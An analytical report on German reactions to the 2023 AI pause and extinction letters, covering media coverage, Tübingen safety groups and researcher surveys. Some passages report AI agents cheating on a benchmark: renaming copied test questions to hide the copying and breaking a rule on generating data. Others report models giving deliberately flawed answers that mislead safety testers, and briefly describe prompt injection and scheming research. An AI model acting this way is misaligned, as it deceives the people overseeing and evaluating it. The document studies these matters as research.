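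Whether anyone can stop AI is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Many people who fear a technology also think that nobody can stop it, which makes them more afraid. Schmidhuber gave a more relevant reason in another interview, where he described a progression from sticks and rocks through gunpowder to rockets and drones. He said that people who used a new technology for their own ends had always ended up facing it too, because their opponents were also learning to use it.

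That is a fair reply to fears about misuse. If criminals use AI to find security holes, companies can use it to close them. It is less convincing as a reply to fears about loss of control, because gunpowder never had a goal of its own. Defenders could rely on a friendly AI system only if it stayed under control, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

Barbara Budrich, a publisher, and Jannik Esser, a master's student in computer science, came to a milder conclusion in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* ("ChatGPT on its way to world domination?"), a 2023 article in a German journal for social and political education. They considered the dangers real but attributed them to people who use a powerful tool for their own interests. They discussed cheating in exams, breaches of copyright, discrimination, disinformation and the control of information by authoritarian governments, and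 pointed out that the AI itself had not turned "evil" in any of these cases.

The conclusion follows from their choice of examples, as they partly acknowledged by limiting it to those cases. Every example involves people who break rules, pursue profit or pass on their own prejudices. None resembles the accidental harm from a flawed reward that Hutter and his co-authors described the same autumn.

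### Near and distant failures

A colleague could accept all of this and still think that loss of control was too far away to deserve much attention. Gasser's complaint about AGI and Kristian Kersting's case against Hoos in December 2023 were both objections of this kind. Hoos answered that another sudden leap was possible, while Hutter and his co-authors disputed that loss of control was so far away.

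Antonio Krüger, the chief executive of DFKI, took a position between the two camps. The federal government had appointed him to represent Germany among the 96 experts who worked on the first full international report on AI safety. When the report appeared in January 2025, DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) quoted him as saying that he saw the greatest danger in faulty AI systems. He said that AI that does not work as people intend could gradually influence society once it had become an important part of everyday life.

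Taken alone, this is close to the gradual loss of control that Hutter and his co-authors feared. But the examples in DFKI's press release are of more ordinary problems, such as systems that invent facts, misunderstand cause and effect, lack context, or give distorted answers because their training data are mostly in English. The release mentions loss of control in a single sentence, as a controversial point.

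Krüger's proposals also reflected a concern about reliability. He recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine machine learning with formally encoded knowledge about the world. Schmid had called for similar research in 2023, and Hoos has long admired strict logical methods. The three wanted roughly the same kind of AI, although one had signed both letters, one had signed only one and one had signed neither. Krüger differed from the other two more on politics. He wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety-related technology and promote innovation, rather than rely on regulation alone to contain the risks.

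A more reliable system is not always safer. A model that understands cause and effect and never invents facts would be much better at most tasks, including evading its overseers if it had a reason to. Krüger's programme would reduce the dangers he named. It could also help with loss of control, insofar as formal methods let people check what a system will do, but it would not by itself give the system the right goals.

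### A pause as the wrong remedy

The most widely shared objection was to the pause itself, and it came from people who agreed about little else. Gasser, Schmidhuber, Dabrock and even Schmid thought that a halt would not happen. In Zurich, Andreas Krause of the ETH AI Center doubted that anyone could enforce one, because of the huge commercial and strategic interests behind the technology. His ETH News interview was headlined *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, which adds the concern that a freeze could make matters worse, presumably because developers would carry on in secret.

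LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, called for faster research rather than a pause, and for a publicly funded international supercomputer on which researchers could build open models. Its proposal resembles the "CERN for AI" that Hoos wanted, although he had signed the Pause letter.

The endorsers had a partial answer to Schmidhuber's argument against a pause. In his interview with the Humboldt Foundation, Hoos had presented the pause as time for study and rule-making, not as a solution in itself. The leading companies were also American, so the US government could have stopped most of them without a treaty. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument against a six-month pause, but the argument is much stronger against a six-year pause, which would have given other countries time to catch up. None of the endorsers in Germany explained how anyone would verify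 a long halt across borders.

### News reports in the spring of 2023

The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) did not mention in its report on the Pause letter that anyone in Germany had signed. The headline began *Gruppe um Elon Musk* ("Group around Elon Musk"). The report named nine signatories: Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and five specialists from North America (Stuart Russell, Grady Booch, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus).

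The FAZ called the appeal dramatic, but its report was sober and fairly thorough. It quoted the letter at length, explained what a black-box model is, and made clear that FLI did not want to halt all AI development, but it quoted no critic. It mentioned Germany only once, naming Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg as a developer of large language models. The report thus presented Germany as a competitor in the AI race, without mentioning the researchers there who were worried about it.

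In March, DW quoted a critic, Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who said that such statements were meant to raise hype. She saw no need to "pull the handbrake" and asked for more transparency instead. In its 30 May report on the Extinction statement, DW named Hinton and Bengio, the heads of three AI companies, a former president of Estonia, the podcaster Sam Harris and the singer Grimes. It named nobody from Germany, although four AI scientists there were on the published list by the following day. The name of DW's chief news anchor, Brent Goff, appeared on the list later.

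Both DW reports credit international news agencies (AP and Reuters in March, and AFP as well in May), which probably explains most of their choice of names. Agencies write for customers in many countries and choose names that people everywhere will recognise. An editor in Bonn or Berlin with an hour to publish would have needed a good reason to search a long list of signatories for someone from Saarbrücken.

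The trade press also led with famous names, and The Decoder put Musk, Wozniak and Bengio in its headline. The industrial news site All About Industries opened by asking whether the world was witnessing the birth of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Jungkunz preferred Goethe's ballad of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Goethe's story fits better because the broom has no malice and simply carries on with its task.

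Like the other articles, Jungkunz's introduced the letter with Musk, Wozniak and Harari, but unlike them it gave most of its space to Schmid and Dabrock, who both worked in the newspaper's region. A German signatory could get into the newspaper when editors had a local reason to look for one. The article appeared almost four weeks after the letter, so Jungkunz also had more time than the newsrooms that covered the launch. He wrote about fake news rather than extinction, which suited what Schmid had to say.

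These reports are a very small sample. German news media published more than a thousand articles about AI in March and April 2023, and another newspaper may well have quoted Hutter from the SMC's collection. Still, people could easily have concluded from the early reports on each letter's launch that rich Americans were warning about a technology that some of them were selling.

Journalists had picked up that suspicion by June. The Science Media Center wrote in its introduction to the briefing on the AI Act that new open letters and warnings were appearing almost every week. The moderator said that journalists had sent in many versions of the same question, which was how to judge these warnings when critics saw them as a strategy to secure markets at the expense of small start-ups. He put it to Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford. She replied that the AI Act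 made allowances for small firms, and that a company without the staff to build an unbiased system should perhaps not offer one to the criminal courts. She did not address the signatories' motives, and none of them was on the panel.

### Content analyses of German AI coverage

News coverage of AI had risen before either letter appeared. *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Published articles about artificial intelligence"), a chart from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), uses counts from 34 print and online news media with the largest market shares in Germany. The data come from an opinion monitor at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), which is unconnected to the Center for AI Safety, also abbreviated CAIS.

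| Period | Articles about AI per month |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 (average) | 108 |
| 2021 (average) | 122 |
| 2022 (average) | 113 |
| January 2023 | 365 |
| February 2023 | 552 |
| March 2023 | 500 |
| April 2023 | 576 |
| May 2023 | 674 |

News coverage of AI grew most in January and February, after the release of ChatGPT. The Pause letter came out at the end of March, so most of its effect should appear in April, when coverage rose by 15 per cent, to only 4 per cent above its February level. The Extinction statement came too late in May to explain much of that month's total. The letters may have changed what journalists wrote about AI, but they can't have been the main reason journalists wrote so much about it.

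The most relevant content analysis covers both letters. In *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* ("Artificial intelligence in media discourse"), Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025) examined whether journalists discussed social justice. They studied 2,217 articles that nine print and online outlets with large audiences published in the twelve months from December 2022, or about five a week per outlet. They combined four methods, including a count based on hand-coded articles.

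The Otto Brenner Stiftung (2025), the trade-union foundation that published the study, writes in the foreword that a view stressing the opportunities of AI prevails once dystopian catastrophe scenarios are set aside. This suggests that German readers saw catastrophe in some articles and opportunity in most of the rest. But this is the publisher's summary of public debate, and it includes no figure for the share of articles about catastrophe. Grittmann and her colleagues were studying social justice, so their research question would not have required one.

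Communication researchers found that articles about ChatGPT and similar systems in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024 featured mainly representatives of scientific institutions and for-profit companies. Since scientists were well represented in that coverage, the absence of German professors from the FAZ and DW reports seems more likely to reflect quick reporting on an American letter than a habit of ignoring scientists. None of these analyses measured how often signatories from Germany appeared, so impressions from individual articles remain the best evidence of that.

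### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

When FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, The Decoder again listed Wozniak, along with Richard Branson, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It also quoted Stuart Russell as saying that the statement was not a call for a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

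By 2026, an endorser could get more space in the press to explain himself. On 29 January, the business newspaper Handelsblatt printed Luisa Bomke's two-page interview with Russell. In her first question, Bomke described him as an optimist who had turned sceptic. Russell rejected the label, saying that someone who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding is not a sceptic about nuclear energy. He considered it a compliment to AI to say that it could become powerful enough to be a threat.

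Bomke asked Russell about extinction and whether the probability was really as high as 50 per cent. Russell said yes, but attributed the estimate, a range of 5 to 50 per cent, to Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023. Russell's own forecast was a 75 per cent chance that the AI bubble would burst, because the necessary breakthroughs would not come in time. He said the other 25 per cent was in some ways worse, because people would then have systems more powerful than themselves and no way to control them.

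He proposed behavioural red lines, things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, passing itself off as human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These rules answer Gasser's 2023 objection better than the Pause letter did, because regulators can apply them to products already on the market without relying on anyone's forecast of AGI.

In the interview, Bomke also asked Russell about productivity, labour shortages and whether Europe needed its own powerful models for political independence. Russell replied that the need for such models depended on whether Europeans thought they had to develop a technology that could wipe them out. He added that many of the promised benefits did not require AGI. Hoos had said the same in 2023. The business newspaper Handelsblatt took its headline from a remark about shareholders who replace their chief executive with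 a machine.

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, proposed a pause in the AI race, prompted by the rapid progress of its models, according to *OpenAI-Rivale Anthropic schlägt Pause im KI-Wettlauf vor* ("OpenAI rival Anthropic proposes pause in AI race"), a report on stol.it, a German-language news site in South Tyrol. The company rejected one-sided pauses because they would only change who was in the lead, and it planned to work with others on a system for checking that every participant kept to a moratorium. It thus treated enforcement as a technical problem to solve, whereas Gasser, Krause and Schmidhuber had all said in 2023 that nobody could enforce a pause. The report also noted that Musk had called for a pause in 2023 while setting up his own AI company.

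## Research groups and projects: whether the minority grew after 2023

Research on keeping AI systems under control has grown in Germany since the 2023 letters, most visibly in Tübingen. In July 2026 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen listed 12 research groups. Three have "safety" in their names, and all three started after the letters came out. None of their leaders is among the 18 people in Germany who had signed the Extinction statement by October 2024, although two of the three leaders took up their posts in Tübingen only a year later.

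### The three safety groups in Tübingen

The ELLIS Institute shares all three groups with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The details below come from the Max Planck Institute's *Research Overview* for Jonas Geiping's group and from the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* for the two newer groups.

| Leader | Group | Start | Stated interests |
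| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jonas Geiping | Safety- and Efficiency-Aligned Learning | October 2023 | attacks on language models, watermarks, privacy, efficient training |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | AI Safety and Alignment | 1 September 2025 | alignment of autonomous agents, evaluations, informing the public about the leading models |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | COMPASS | 1 October 2025 | security and alignment of AI agents, including agents that work together |

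On its page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Geiping's group asks whether language models can ever be made "safe" and how to define the word. Much of its work is about security and privacy. A watermark, for example, helps people recognise machine-written text but would not stop a system that resisted correction.

Abdelnabi also comes from computer security. She co-wrote the first paper to identify *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, for example, and an AI system that reads the page follows them. The system is then under the attacker's control, which differs from most accounts of loss of control, where nobody controls it.

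Andriushchenko's interests are the closest to the 2023 warnings. His profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists priorities that include the risks of automating AI research and the bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

### Using one AI system to supervise another

As AI systems improve, people find it harder to check their work, so developers increasingly use one language model to grade or train another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Geiping advised on the experimental design.

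The researchers first needed a measure of similarity. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will both be right on about 81 per cent of them by chance, so simply counting how often they agree makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A higher score means their errors overlap. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the measure uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

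Nine models graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but after the researchers controlled for it, each judge still showed a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a Llama model that had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

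Goel and colleagues also had weaker models train stronger ones, which is roughly the position people would be in with a system more intelligent than themselves. On average, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, higher than its teacher's 79.2 per cent. It gained most on tasks where the two models made different mistakes.

The best models seem to be becoming more alike. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The errors overlapped more in the stronger bands, so an AI overseer might miss the mistakes that people most need it to catch.

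These correlations come from multiple-choice tests and concern ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate evasion. An overseer could make the same mistakes in chemistry as a model and still notice the model copying itself to another server.

### AI agents that train other models

Andriushchenko's group has tested how much AI research an AI agent can do without help. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a raw language model and told it to raise the model's score on a particular test. This is a small version of *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The agent had ten hours on one high-end chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

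There were 28 combinations of four raw models and seven tests, which ranged from school arithmetic to health advice. The leading agents attempted each combination three times. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the raw models and 51.1 per cent for the versions their makers had trained for public use.

The comparison with 7.5 overstates the agents' success, because the raw models reached 18.1 when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. But the agents were improving fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9. On a narrow task, an agent could already beat the professionals. One agent trained Google's Gemma model to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version, built to do many other things as well, scored 67.

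The March figures are already out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, includes newer results for three of the four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of them, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent. The official version scored 44.8 per cent, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed nearly four-fifths of the gap. Opus 4.6 had closed a little over a third across all four models, but the comparison is rough because some models may be easier to train than others.

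Several agents also broke the rules. The researchers had another language model check the runs, and it flagged Opus 4.6 for cheating 12 times in 84 runs, mostly over material from a programming test. In one case Opus had renamed functions in copied test questions, which the researchers took for an attempt to hide the copying. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's interface. After several training attempts failed, it did so anyway around the seventh hour. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see, so it may not have broken the rule deliberately.

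They also argue that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, because Opus, the highest scorer, had violations most often. Their figures don't support this very well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only 1.6 points behind, and had no violations in any run.

The violations resemble the Hugging Face incident on a much smaller scale. The benchmark does not test whether an agent would resist being switched off, so the violations are not evidence that it would.

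Geiping and Andriushchenko co-authored *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026), which found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them useless. The errors keep users from getting a working recipe for a weapon, but a tester who takes the answers at face value will misjudge the model. More capable models were better at producing such answers.

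### Safety, reliability and fairness

Many German researchers use the word "safe" for work that has little to do with the 2023 warnings. DFKI's *IASEAI’2026 Conference*, a report on a meeting in Paris in February 2026, gives algorithms that decide who gets a loan, what news people see and how the police organise their work as examples of why safe AI matters. RC Trust's *Making AI understandable, safe and trustworthy* (2026) focuses mainly on why an AI system makes a certain decision and whether people can trust it.

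These are serious problems, but a bank can switch off an unfair loan system. Reliability researchers study whether a system does its task correctly, and fairness researchers study whether it treats people justly. Researchers who work on loss of control study whether people could still stop or correct the system if it failed at both.

Research on catastrophic risk isn't always clearly separate from other AI research. CERTAIN, a European research centre that works with DFKI, uses the heading *AI Safety, Alignment, Machine Ethics* to cover both unintended harm in general and systems that become "difficult to control" as they grow more autonomous. A method for explaining a loan decision might also help someone find out whether an AI agent is hiding something.

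By this test, Andriushchenko's group works largely on loss of control, and Geiping's and Abdelnabi's groups partly do. Germany has at least these three groups and may have more, because nobody keeps a national register and others may do relevant work under another name. The three still make up a quarter of the groups at one of the country's leading AI institutes.

Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping also taught a master's course together, *AI Safety*, at the University of Tübingen in the summer of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn finished his doctorate in Tübingen in 2023, on a subject unrelated to AI safety, and then founded Apollo Research. The Tübingen AI Center featured the company in *Meet our Alumnus*. Apollo studies *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own.

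### Endorsing the warnings and studying the risk

Frank Hutter, who signed both 2023 letters, leads a group at the same institute, but it is not one of the three. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Research Groups* lists him as head of AutoML, which works on automating machine learning. Andriushchenko, also at the institute, treats the automation of AI research as a source of risk. The good evidence of Hutter's concern comes from his signatures and the paper he co-authored rather than from his group's main subject.

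Not everyone who studies the risk expects a catastrophe. In August 2026 Geiping did not sound alarmed when he discussed models escaping onto the internet. Alexander Panfilov, the first author of the paper on dishonest answers and a doctoral student of both Geiping and Andriushchenko, is more open about his worries. He writes on his website that he is an AI doomer "roughly four days a week". This is a joke, but he probably would not make it if he thought the danger was negligible.

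Bernhard Schölkopf was not listed as a signatory of the Extinction statement in October 2024, but he was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Cyber Valley, the regional AI network, names him and Andriushchenko as contributors to the report. Schölkopf evidently considers the subject worth his time, but advising on the report is not evidence of which side someone takes. Its senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of such warnings.

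The growth in Tübingen is evidence that loss of control over AI has become a respectable research topic, but much weaker evidence that more professors now fear extinction.

### The Karlsruhe project and a novelist's case for concern

The federal research ministry also funded a project about the warnings themselves. Reinhard Heil led it in 2024 and 2025 at ITAS, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's institute for technology assessment, which studies the social consequences of new technologies. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* examines whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence.

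Heil's team planned to review the literature and then conduct a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The team would then interview experts to relate the results to Germany. ITAS justified the work partly by saying that considering the risks early was crucial to the commercial success of AI. None of the titles that ITAS lists for the project mentions the survey or the interviews, so the literature review is its main published result.

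In March 2024 the German journal for technology assessment, TATuP, published Heil's interview with Karl von Wendt, *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"). Von Wendt wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels under the name Karl Olsberg. He complained that Germany hardly took AI risks seriously. Heil disagreed, pointing to studies by technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and others, but conceded that uncontrollable AI had received less attention. Heil called it a very speculative possibility and asked why it was urgent.

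Von Wendt used "uncontrollable AI" to mean much the same as loss of control, but he took his argument from economics. He gave the example of hiring a contractor to build a house. It is hard to explain exactly what you want, the contractor may prefer to do as little work as possible for the money, and defects may not appear for years. He thought all of this would be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and can't take it to court.

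Heil then asked whether loss of control required AGI or whether more specialised systems could cause it. Von Wendt thought that the ability to plan, combined with superhuman skill at manipulating people or technical systems, might be enough. Such an AI might be unable to fry an egg, but it could get people to do what it needed. This is a good response to Kristian Kersting's pizza example, since a system without an oven could try to persuade someone who has one, though it might not succeed.

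Von Wendt supported a moratorium on general systems, but not on specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hoos had made nearly the same distinction at the press briefing in December 2023. Von Wendt also wanted research into the exact conditions under which AI becomes uncontrollable, so that governments could draw red lines before anyone reached them. The Karlsruhe team instead studied how people argue about the danger.

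### The 2026 review *AI going rogue?*

*AI going rogue?* (2026), by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, examines the often unstated assumptions behind arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The researchers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers, with at least two of the three assessing each one. They asked how the papers defined AI and risk, how they dealt with time and probability, and which economic, material and social conditions they considered.

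Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people. A considerable number connected loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar qualities, and tended to assume that machines would acquire them. Bareis and colleagues rightly object that nobody has shown how better algorithms would produce consciousness. But von Wendt, in an interview with the project, had made a case for concern that did not depend on consciousness.

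The reviewers also found many attempts to calculate when a catastrophe might happen or how likely it was. One author proposed 5 per cent as a limit for acceptable risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make speculation look precise, and some of the figures do have very little support. Yet the reviewers also make a judgement about probability, though without a number, when they conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise.

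The Karlsruhe team's most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that forecasts of explosive growth in machine intelligence leave out physical limits and the diminishing returns from research. PostTrainBench can help test part of that dispute, because it measures how well AI can take over the work of improving AI. Rapid gains on small models don't establish that an explosion will follow, but they make the question less speculative than it was when the team did its search.

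The finding also doesn't describe the paper that Hutter wrote with Bengio and others. That paper starts with investment and the cost of chips, and one of its two routes to catastrophe depends on competition between companies. A critic testing the best version of the argument would have to answer that paper, and the review's criticisms about consciousness and missing economics would not be enough to do so.

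The review discusses Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has worked at universities in Erlangen and Bochum. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, possibly through extinction. This claim is far stronger than the Extinction statement, so he counts as an endorser, although a search of the 2023 signature lists would miss him.

Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover all publications or all views. They chose peer-reviewed work to get careful arguments, but many AI safety experiments first appear as preprints or company reports. Their review mostly examines how authors reason, and finding bad arguments for a danger doesn't show that the danger isn't real. Their account of politics is also unreliable in places. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he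 had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would kill everyone.

### Disagreement and agreement in Bielefeld

The Karlsruhe team treated the warnings mainly as a narrative. A workshop at Bielefeld University's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research from 24 to 26 September 2025 brought together people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harm. One reason for meeting, according to the university's announcement, *AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, was "fierce disagreement" over which risks to consider. The participants came from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience, mathematics and the social sciences.

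The organisers, Koch, Paaßen and Herbert, write in *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape* that researchers disagree even about what present AI systems can do. Some fear that people will overestimate the technology and replace workers with systems that aren't good enough, while others fear that people will underestimate it and fail to prepare for the harm it could do. Both mistakes are possible at once, since a company can trust a chatbot too much with its accounts and also underestimate its ability to break into a network. But researchers who focus on one mistake tend to rank the risks differently from those who focus on the other.

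Some workshop participants also had doubts about alignment. One approach is to define a zone of safe operation mathematically and prove that a system will never leave it, which is close to André Platzer's field of formal verification. They objected that the definition would always miss rare or unforeseen situations, such as a hacking attack.

Critics of the 2023 letters often complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harm. The organisers, citing media studies, thought that public debate focused mostly on economic risks such as job losses, at the expense of other risks, especially those to marginalised groups. If they are right, the focus on economic risks diverted more attention than the warnings did.

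Participants could agree that consciousness has little to do with how dangerous an AI system is. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about superintelligence, discussed the workshop's themes with two of the organisers on Interspaces' podcast *AI Risk and Safety Landscape*.

Koch and his co-organisers also saw signs of agreement that further massive scaling of AI models was inadvisable, at least until there were convincing safety measures. They suggested smaller models for particular purposes instead. They reported no vote or head count, so the agreement may have been weaker than it sounds. Still, it was close to the Pause letter's proposal, and some of those who agreed were worried about discrimination and unreliable software rather than extinction.

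## Surveys, funding and careers: why so few signed

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers in Germany why they did not sign the 2023 letters. Explanations for the small number of signatories therefore rest on indirect evidence, mostly from international surveys. The table ranks six explanations, starting with the best supported.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
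| They put present harms first | Researchers name misuse or disinformation as their main worry, ahead of extinction | good |
| They shared the worry but disliked the letters | Many people who did not sign still give extinction a real chance | good for the shared worry, thin for the dislike |
| They thought AGI too distant | People who expect AGI later worry less, and worry grows as AGI gets closer | mixed |
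| They did not know the safety literature | Researchers who learn about it become more worried | weak |
| Funding and industry ties favoured other topics | Researchers who depend less on either sign more often | conjecture |
| The most concerned had left Germany | Germans abroad signed at a higher rate than those at home | conjecture |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. For example, a professor who thinks AGI is decades away may also dislike Elon Musk.

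### The nearest thing to a German survey

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a survey of AI researchers in Germany. Its first author is Philipp Brauner, not Hutter's co-author Jan Brauner. The team, at RWTH Aachen, collected usable answers from 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany. Each expert rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), and put the same statements to 1,100 members of the German public.

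| In ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 |

The experts nearly ruled out extinction within ten years, but they were almost evenly balanced on whether AI would be more intelligent than people by then. They considered a loss of control somewhat unlikely, while the public considered it somewhat likely.

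These averages are rough because only about 25 experts rated each statement, perhaps 16 of them from Germany. The researchers first wrote to people in their own academic networks, so the sample may lean towards Aachen, where four of the 2023 signatories worked. They did not publish separate results for Germany, but someone could calculate them from the data they put online.

The ten-year limit also matters, because an expert could give "destroys humanity" the lowest possible rating and still sign the undated Extinction statement.

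Other German research on expert opinion covered different subjects. *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft* ("The responsibility of science", 2023), a press release from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, appeared three weeks after the Extinction statement. It describes a survey of 72 international experts on how language models would affect scientific work. The experts expected the benefits to clearly outweigh the harm, but they worried about disinformation. ITAS lists no results from the expert survey the Karlsruhe project had planned.

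### Present harms first

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team asked people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents who named their country, 29 per cent lived in the European Union, but the paper has no figures for Germany.

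Only 3.4 per cent gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Ute Schmid had signed the Pause letter, and her fear of propaganda was similar to these more common concerns.

The 3.4 per cent figure is easy to misread because respondents could name only one main worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and is certain of a flood of fake news may well write "fake news". The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 per cent worried most about alignment and control, 2.0 per cent about advanced AI and 1.0 per cent about human disempowerment. The team filed the reply "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under a separate heading for unspecified safety fears. A broader category for loss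 of control would have included perhaps one respondent in ten. The team acknowledged part of this in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which says the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

Even one in ten is a small minority, which is consistent with the low number of signatures. Researchers can put present harms first without believing that talk of extinction distracts from them, and none of these surveys included a question about distraction. The evidence for that belief in Germany comes from individuals such as Urs Gasser and, at Science Media Center Germany's 2023 briefing, Kristian Kersting.

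Hype was the main worry of 5.1 per cent of respondents, a larger share than named existential risk. Researchers in that group would have had little reason to sign a letter that looked to them like more hype.

### Worry without a signature

In October 2023, a few months after the letters, the research organisation AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues took part, about 15 per cent of those the team reached. One co-author worked at the University of Bonn, whose ethics committee approved the survey. Frank Hutter is among the participants who agreed to be named.

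The team asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It gave three versions of the question to different randomly chosen groups.

| Version | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

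The second row should not be higher than the first, because extinction caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI. It is higher, which suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind and reacted to the wording. Grace and colleagues mention an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked about the risk.

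Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view, and O'Donovan and colleagues objected that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they could predict the future. But their own question allowed only one worry, which pushed answers away from existential risk. The two results are compatible, since most AI researchers seem to give extinction a small but real chance and to worry more about something else.

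At least half of the respondents put the probability at 5 per cent or more. If half of the up to 150 AI professors appointed in Germany since 2018 agreed, that would be about 75 people, six times the 12 known to have signed either letter. Professors in Germany may be less worried than the average conference author. Grace and colleagues give no figure for Germany, but the median was 5 per cent for people with a first degree from Europe, the same as for North America, and 10 per cent for Asia. So there is little reason to think that Canadian academics signed so much more often than German ones because they were more worried.

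*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar mixture of worry and reserve among 111 experts, most of them academics. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Such a respondent might support safety research and still find the Extinction statement exaggerated.

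The Pause letter's call for a training freeze probably also discouraged researchers from signing. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5 per cent chose "much slower" and 30 per cent "somewhat slower", while 38 per cent wanted progress to speed up. A training freeze was therefore much less popular than safety research, which 70 per cent wanted society to prioritise more.

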